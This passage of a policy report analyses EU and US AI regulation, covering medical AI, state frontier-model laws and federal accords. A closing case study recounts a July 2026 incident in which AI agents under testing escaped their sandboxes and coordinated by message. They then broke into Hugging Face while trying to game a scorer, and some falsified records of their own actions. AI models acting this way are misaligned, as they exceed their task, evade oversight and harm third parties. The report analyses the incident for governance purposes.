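Device makers worried that they wouldn't have enough time. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German medical technology association, asked for at least 24 more months and warned that safe, established devices could disappear from the European market. The association had an obvious interest in a delay, but it could point out that the EU had already extended its device law's deadlines several times. The final regulation gave device makers twelve months.

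The additional duties can affect patients. Consider a hypothetical trial of the retina software on 1,000 people who have the disease. The software detects it in 810 of the 900 people from groups that were common in the training photographs (90 percent), but in only 60 of the 100 people from groups that were rare in them (60 percent). Overall it detects 87 percent of cases, so it would pass a clinical study with a target of 85 percent for all patients together. The AI Act requires the company to look for such gaps in its data and address them. Under device law, a careful notified body might also ask for each group's figures, but patients would have to rely on it to be careful.

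### Parliament's plan for product laws

Much of the negotiation in 2026 concerned Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the EU's product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in a product covered by Section A, such as a medical device or a toy, must meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the product law. The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, but the Commission is supposed to write similar requirements into those product laws over time.

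On March 26 the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that would have moved every law in Section A to Section B. Business groups had argued that all of companies' AI duties should be in the product law they already follow. Medical Device Network reports the same preference among many people who work with AI-enabled devices. But device law did not yet contain equivalent AI requirements. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the duties that come with it.

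Doctors and hospitals mostly opposed the move as well. In their *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026), CPME and HOPE, the European associations of doctors and hospitals, accepted that device law ensures general safety and performance but wanted to keep the AI Act's requirements alongside it. In *European Doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices* (2026), CPME's president, Ole Johan Bakke, named human oversight as one of the safeguards at risk and warned that losing it could make doctors trust AI less. Lower trust could in turn have slowed the adoption of medical AI, which supporters of the change wanted to speed up.

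The member states' governments refused to go that far. Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a confidential note from April, records "no support" for such a radical change, which would have largely exempted whole sectors for the foreseeable future. It offered Parliament a compromise with five elements:

- a way to switch off an AI Act requirement where a product law has a similar one
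- guidelines on combining procedures under the two laws
- a narrower definition of a safety component
- confirmation that companies need not manage risks that the AI doesn't affect
- confirmation that manufacturers keep their existing choice of assessment procedure

The note also listed further concessions in case Parliament wanted more, including moving some product laws, such as the machinery law, to Section B. The final deal in May moved only the machinery law. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Germany, which has a large machinery industry, had pushed hard to limit the Act's effect on industrial companies.

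Machinery makers now have to follow only their own product law on most points. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to that law that reflect the AI Act's, and these must apply by August 2, 2028, the same date as for other products. If the Commission meets this deadline, protection against accidents may end up much the same. EDRi and its partners worry more about other harms to workers. Software in a factory machine can set the pace of work and monitor the people who use it, and the groups argue that safety law was not designed to deal with that.

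Medical devices stayed in Section A. But by August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because a product law provides equal or better protection. For the retina software, the Commission could plausibly limit some documentation duties. Dropping the bias checks would be harder to justify, unless device law came to require them too. The narrower definition of a safety component will not help the company, because its software is itself the medical device.

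How the AI Act treats medical devices may still change, although Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* considers the matter settled. The Commission has separately proposed moving them to Section B as part of a revision of device law, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). The Commission could restore some of the AI requirements later, but by March it had not proposed measures to do so. The proposal was still pending in July, when BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI embedded medical devices* (2026), a letter from consumer, medical and digital-rights organizations, called it an "unacceptable rollback".

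### Device review and state health laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal AI law, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices nationwide. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist's interpretation. By mid-2025 it had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. For most of them, the manufacturer showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial.

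The FDA comes close to passing all four tests for an institutional home when the risk is that a device harms patients. Without relying on a law about AI, it has a mandate that covers safety and effectiveness, can demand evidence, employs specialists who can assess it, and can keep a device off the market or order a recall.

The FDA can regulate software only if it counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded from that definition most administrative software and some software that gives doctors advice whose basis they can check themselves. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which selected patients for extra nursing, would probably fall outside the FDA's authority, as would insurers' programs for deciding which treatments to pay for. Several states have written laws about the insurers' programs.

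California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to review claims but allows only a physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The software must consider the patient's medical history and cannot rely only on data about groups. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Requiring human review may not ensure that claims are reviewed carefully, though. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

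States have also passed laws on therapy chatbots. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there can still use AI for tasks such as keeping records, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed similar restrictions. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human and limits advertising and the sale of users' data.

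Whether these laws apply depends heavily on the purpose a company offers its product for. If a person discusses depression with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody sells as a therapist, Illinois would have difficulty showing that the developer was offering therapy. The FDA faces a similar limit because software is normally a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A specialized regulator can therefore supervise the retina software closely while a patient shows the same photograph to a chatbot the regulator has never reviewed.

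### Why the newer rules came first

EU negotiators agreed on the rules for recruitment and for general-purpose models in the same deal in December 2023. The duties for general-purpose models applied 20 months later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year after that. The duties for recruitment will apply four years after the deal, almost eight years after the White Paper singled out recruitment as high-risk.

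The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and late national authorities, and neither its supporters nor its critics cite a need to concentrate on frontier models. The order in which the rules take effect is therefore weak evidence for the complaint that frontier risks have pushed everyday harms aside. The chapter on general-purpose models was easier to put into practice because it relied on a Code of Practice that was ready in July 2025 and on one enforcer, the Commission, which supervises relatively few developers. The recruitment rules needed detailed standards and working authorities in 27 countries, and they affect many more companies.

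Industry also asked for relief from the newer rules on models with systemic risk. According to Euronews, the technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission's proposal did not raise the "outdated compute threshold" for these models. The final regulation left the threshold unchanged.

The postponement counts against the claim that lawmakers' focus on hiring and healthcare left frontier models without rules in Europe. In December 2026, the Commission can fine the developer of one of the largest models for failing to assess the risk of losing control of the model. But if a company builds a résumé screener on that model, no authority can yet use the AI Act's high-risk rules to make the company check whether the screener treats women fairly.

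## 2025 to 2026: American rules for frontier developers

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The new law is lighter, covers much the same companies, and has applied since January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and in 2026 the federal government began asking developers for outside checks that no federal statute requires. Hiring tools, health algorithms and deepfakes played little part in these measures, which therefore show what American lawmakers do when they start from frontier models.

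### Which companies SB 53 covers

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Senator Wiener's second bill followed much of the group's advice. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, called the result the first of its kind because its duties fall on the companies that build models rather than the businesses that use them.

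California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law applies to it.

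Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller ones could ignore these duties without risking a fine under the act.

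SB 53 names loss of control directly. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
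- evaded the control of its developer or user

### What developers publish and report

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it decides whether to release a model. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

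A developer does not need such a report for a model it uses only internally. But it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. California's rules therefore clearly cover internal use, while it remains uncertain whether the EU's do.

The act lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no standard for what the company promises. The company must keep its promises, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. That gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a precise commitment is easier to break.

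Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services:

- theft of, tampering with or escape of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

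The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

These definitions leave out some serious failures. Suppose a model copies its weights to an outside server through an open connection and runs there for a week, and nobody is hurt. The first and third categories require death or injury, and the second requires a catastrophe. The fourth might apply if the model hid what it was doing, but otherwise the developer may not have to report anything. The same escape could be reportable under SB 1047 or the EU's Code of Practice.

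The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 percent of revenue, and for one with $20 billion, it is 0.005 percent. The EU could fine the larger company 3 percent of its annual revenue.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

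### Transparency as a first step

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts its case for such a law from the problem that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and may be too late if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence that later laws need. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose them, and public bodies check what the companies claim. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

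This answers Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. But the first half of the scheme is much better developed than the second. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reports, but SB 53 gives it no right to test a model or inspect a company. From January 2027, it must publish anonymized information about incidents every year, but it can only cover incidents that have been reported to it. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

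### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

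The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the two, and the New York State Senate publishes the amended text.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |
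| Full duties | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Publication | A framework, and a report on each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" |
| Ordinary deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
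| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |

If a developer discovers an incident at noon on March 1, 2027, it must report it to New York by noon on March 4 and to California by March 16. Most large developers will operate in both states, so New York's deadline will usually determine how soon they must first report.

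New York's office also has stronger administrative powers. It can write rules, including ones that require more information about incidents and safety plans. Large developers must pay its costs. They must also file a disclosure statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, supporters present the dedicated, fee-funded office as one of the act's main advances over California's law.

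The filing requirement resembles a license, but the act does not let the office refuse a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees it owes.

Hochul's changes weakened the act. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that they lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and that developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended text does not.

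### Illinois adds audits

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes the signing as part of a push by states to build a national framework in the absence of a federal one. The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two, and the state's emergency management agency will administer it in consultation with the attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must report critical incidents to both within 72 hours, or within 24 if the incidents pose an imminent risk to life (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

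The Illinois act introduces a compulsory audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that from 2028 a large developer must each year hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and explains each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report and send the report to the state.

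An audit can show that a company didn't follow its framework. It is less useful if the framework is weak, because a company that promised little would pass by doing only what it promised. New York City's hiring audits, which set no minimum result, have a similar limitation.

All three states gave the work to existing agencies. Two of these agencies plan for disasters, and the third, New York's Department of Financial Services, supervises banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules on them since 2017. Using them was cheaper and quicker than building a new regulator, and they know how to handle urgent reports or company filings. But none had been set up to judge whether a model is trying to evade its developer's controls.

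### The fight over preemption

While states were writing these laws, Congress and the president were trying to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a preemption provision, under which federal law would have overridden state law. The provision would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, including hiring laws like Colorado's, and it made no exception for frontier models. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

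In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force against state AI laws. In it he also directed officials to prepare a federal framework that would replace conflicting state laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review noted. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the act would stand unless Congress or a court intervened.

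The argument for a single national rule is stronger for frontier models than for hiring tools, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a different one for each state. But the three frontier laws now share most of their definitions, so a developer can meet nearly all of their requirements with one framework. MultiState suggested in 2025 that such coordination could help the laws withstand preemption. That may have been one motive for New York's amendments, although Hochul cited a lack of specificity.

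California and New York can also each accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Although California did not want Congress to override its rules, SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Opponents of preemption feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. In a letter to the Senate on September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations argued against such an exchange. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and a guarantee that states could go further (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and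 Common Sense Media, which work mostly on everyday harms. The letter also mentions safety rules for children's chatbots as deserving attention, so at least these groups did not treat frontier risks and everyday harms as competing priorities.

### Federal requests without a statute

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Later that year the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models and develops ways of measuring them, but it works with developers through voluntary agreements.

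In June 2026 a new executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. A month is a long time for a company racing its competitors, but it lets evaluators find problems while the developer can still fix them in private. Developers can refuse the request without breaking the law.

Pressure on the companies grew that summer, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House announced at the same time that the government would replace the term "artificial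 intelligence" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026), and "super intelligence" now appears in the names of government programs.

The accord had no dates at first. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation. Trump called it "morally binding".

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to continue the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

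The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members asked the president's science advisers to study risks, and that one of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

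On December 3 the Force and the six companies finally agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

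The deadline for hiring auditors comes at least a year before Illinois will require an audit, but the companies have not set a date for finishing the audits. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), the companies and the government have also not fully defined the "key areas" that the internal controls must monitor. An auditor hired on December 31 may therefore start work before there is agreement on what to check.

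Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. The Force's new deadlines and the 30-day assessment are also voluntary, and nothing in the accord lets the Force fine a company that misses a deadline. As of December 2026, all the binding safety rules written for frontier developers come from the states. SB 53 already applies, the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

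State law could make some of the voluntary promises enforceable. If a company's published framework says that an outside auditor will review its controls every year, SB 53 requires the company to follow through. If no audit takes place, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company can avoid that risk by leaving the promise out of its framework.

Voluntary requests can still influence companies, because the president has other ways to put pressure on them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, developers already treat the government's assessment almost as permission. But officials can apply such an arrangement unevenly, and the next president can drop it.

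### Three bills in Congress and Anthropic's draft

Congress also began with transparency. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, the version discussed in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers under a licensing system and would override state laws on frontier models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, by September 17, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor.

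Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic had circulated its own draft, which Politico published on October 16. In the table, the entries for the three bills are based on Hashim and colleagues, and the entries for Anthropic's draft are based on *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

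| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI | The Commerce Department |
| Testing | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
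| Power to block | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency halts | A federal court decides, at the department's request |
| Standards | No binding federal safety standards | Applied through licensing | Set by the government, possibly with limits on the growth of capabilities | The department may not set them for models or evaluators |
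| State law | Stronger laws remain | Stronger laws remain | Stronger laws remain | Overrides state laws on frontier models |

The SAFE draft would regulate a company's internal work more than the other two would. Evaluators would test a model before release and also before internal deployment, which is the main gap in the European rules. CAISI could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The SAFE draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

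Its weak point is timing. The commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. A halt ordered in the first months would therefore have to rely on whatever information companies and state offices already provided.

Critics of Anthropic's draft objected most to its rules on blocking a model. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

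SB 1047 also left injunctions to judges, and independent review protects companies from a government that uses safety powers to punish its critics. Hashim, who opposes the draft, thinks Anthropic's treatment by the executive branch explains much of it. But a hearing takes time, and a judge with no background knowledge may need weeks to understand a risk that grows daily. The draft also improves on the original FRONTIER Act in how it handles company security, containment failures and automated research.

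The more serious objection is to the combination with preemption. The draft would override the laws of California, New York and Illinois and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, but it would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards. If evaluators turned out to be too lenient, only a new act of Congress could fix the problem. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

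None of these proposals had become law by December 4, 2026. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help the two bills that have only Democratic sponsors, but Trump can veto any bill it passes.

### The four tests

No American body passes all four tests of an institutional home for loss of control.

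| | Mandate | Information | Staff | Change or halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Partly: incident reports and summaries, but no right to examine a model | Partly: an emergency agency with little experience of AI | No |
| New York's new office | Yes | Partly: similar reports, and power to require more | Not yet known | No |
| CAISI | Partly | Only what developers agree to share | Yes | No |
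| Super Intelligence Force | Partly | Only what developers agree to share | Partly: it relies on other agencies and advisers | No |

CAISI's mark for its mandate is based on the Commerce Department's 2025 description of its work, which emphasized cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Force has loss of control on its agenda because of a study it commissioned, but no statute backs the Force. California's mark for staff could improve, since someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois's agency would score about the same as California's, with the advantage of audit reports from 2028.

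None of these bodies passes the fourth test. The frontier laws let state attorneys general sue for penalties but not suspend a model. CAISI has the best testers but depends on developers' consent, while the offices with a legal right to reports have few people who could check them. New York can pass a report to other government bodies, and California can pass one to the federal government, so CAISI might examine an incident reported to a state, but neither CAISI nor the state could then make the developer stop.

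SB 53 and the RAISE Act are almost entirely about frontier models, yet they consist mostly of assessments, reports and internal procedures, as Kaminski's account would predict. Legislators in both states had passed stronger versions that banned unreasonably risky releases, but Newsom vetoed California's and Hochul negotiated New York's away. The final laws appear to lack this ban more because of objections from governors and resistance from industry than because lawmakers had only hiring tools or deepfakes in mind.

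The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Department and CAISI all four elements. If Congress passed it in January 2027 without changing its timetable, most of its measures would take effect in July 2028.

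## July 2026: one break-in by AI agents, tested against each kind of rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI lost control of some of its most capable models for several days, and another company suffered the damage. Most of the laws described so far were already in force or had been passed by then, so we can examine whether and how each one applied.

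### The break-in

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent, a model that carries out a task on a computer by itself, had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, which are isolated computers without open internet access.

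The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages, then a way onto the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack.

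The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, and the scorer would have accepted them, so the attack could not have improved their results. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would reject a code obtained by cheating. Some agents recognized that hacking another company was outside their task and refused to take part. Others had the same doubts but carried on once another agent told them to go ahead.

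The dates matter for the legal analysis:

- **May:** Agents in training start leaving each other messages and get onto the internet. A team at OpenAI notices some of this late in the month.
- **June 27:** A security tool raises an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run. Staff decide that the run can continue.
- **July 5:** OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a shared software service. It makes repairs and resumes testing on July 7.
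- **July 8:** Agents get back onto the internet.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face, which had stopped the intrusion itself, announces it without knowing who was responsible.
- **July 19 to 21:** OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network, traces the attack to its agents and says so publicly.

In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A prototype that the company never intended to release did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, also took part. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

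### The laws applied one at a time

New York City's hiring law covers tools that help employers choose candidates, and the agents weren't used for that. Colorado's SB 26-189 applies only to consequential decisions about people, and it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had been fully in force since May, but it covers intimate images, and the agents took passwords and code.

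The AI Act's high-risk rules would not have applied even without the postponement to December 2027, because a hacking test is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The entry on critical infrastructure covers only AI that a provider intends as a safety component, so it would not cover an agent that broke into a water company's computers from outside.

The remaining laws cover general-purpose and frontier models. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has two rows in the table because the two models were in different legal positions.

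| Law | Did it cover the system? | Did a duty apply in July 2026? | Who held the duty? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | No | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No | No, not yet in force | Nobody | Nobody |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | No | No, postponed | Nobody | Nobody |
| AI Act, general-purpose models: GPT-5.6 Sol | Very probably | Probably | OpenAI | The Commission, but only from August 2 |
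| AI Act, general-purpose models: the prototype | Disputed | Disputed | OpenAI, if anyone | The Commission from August 2, if the Act applies |
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly | Yes, but perhaps not a duty to report the break-in | OpenAI | The attorney general, through a lawsuit for penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | It would have | No, not yet in force | OpenAI, from 2027 | New York's new office and attorney general, from 2027 |

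The laws in the four "no" rows were written to address other problems, so those answers don't count against them. But a legislature could have passed every one of these laws, in its strictest form, without giving any official a reason to look inside OpenAI's test environment.

### California's duty to report

SB 53 was the only American frontier AI law in force. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models, but it is almost certainly a large frontier developer. The law's duties on internal use therefore applied to it, as did any commitments in its published framework.

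It is harder to say whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in the week of OpenAI's announcement, concluded that it did not, because nobody had died or been injured, there was no catastrophe, and in KQED's reading the law excludes this kind of safety test.

However, SB 53's category for models that deceive their developer requires no injury, only a materially greater catastrophic risk. A month after KQED's article, METR reported that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke such deception, while ExploitGym was a test of hacking.

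OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company. It could also say that small falsifications do not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 requires. The second argument seems stronger, but OpenAI weakened it by calling the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.

A report on the break-in would have added little, since OpenAI announced its involvement within two days of detecting the activity. An early report on the agents' takeover of the shared service might have mattered more. If OpenAI had been required to report what it found on July 5, California's 15-day deadline would have been July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been July 8, three days before the attack started. But New York's office will have no power to stop a test, so a faster report would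 have helped only if someone at OpenAI had acted on it.

Even SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have left a gap. It would have banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted training and evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating these models. The bill's requirements to secure a model before training and to report a critical failure of the model's controls would have been more useful.

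### Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The European Commission says the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). It has also said that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when the company's models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software packages.

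Parts of the Act's text support this position. Article 55's reference to risks from a model's development would achieve little if the duties began only on the day of release. A company must also notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. If the drafters wanted to guard against loss of control, as the Act's preamble suggests, it would be strange to leave out the period when a developer knows least about its model.

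The text also supports the case against. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. OpenAI described the main model involved in the break-in as "an internal-only research model prototype that was not intended for release", which fits both exclusions very closely.

The exception in Article 2 for testing in real-world conditions is a poor match for an accidental escape, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The Commission might still cite the exception, since the agents did end up in the real world.

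Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built on concepts such as placing a product on the market. He said there is no consensus on what it allows the AI Office to do about unreleased models. Companies also have a legitimate interest in knowing beforehand which experiments can lead to a fine of 3 percent of their turnover.

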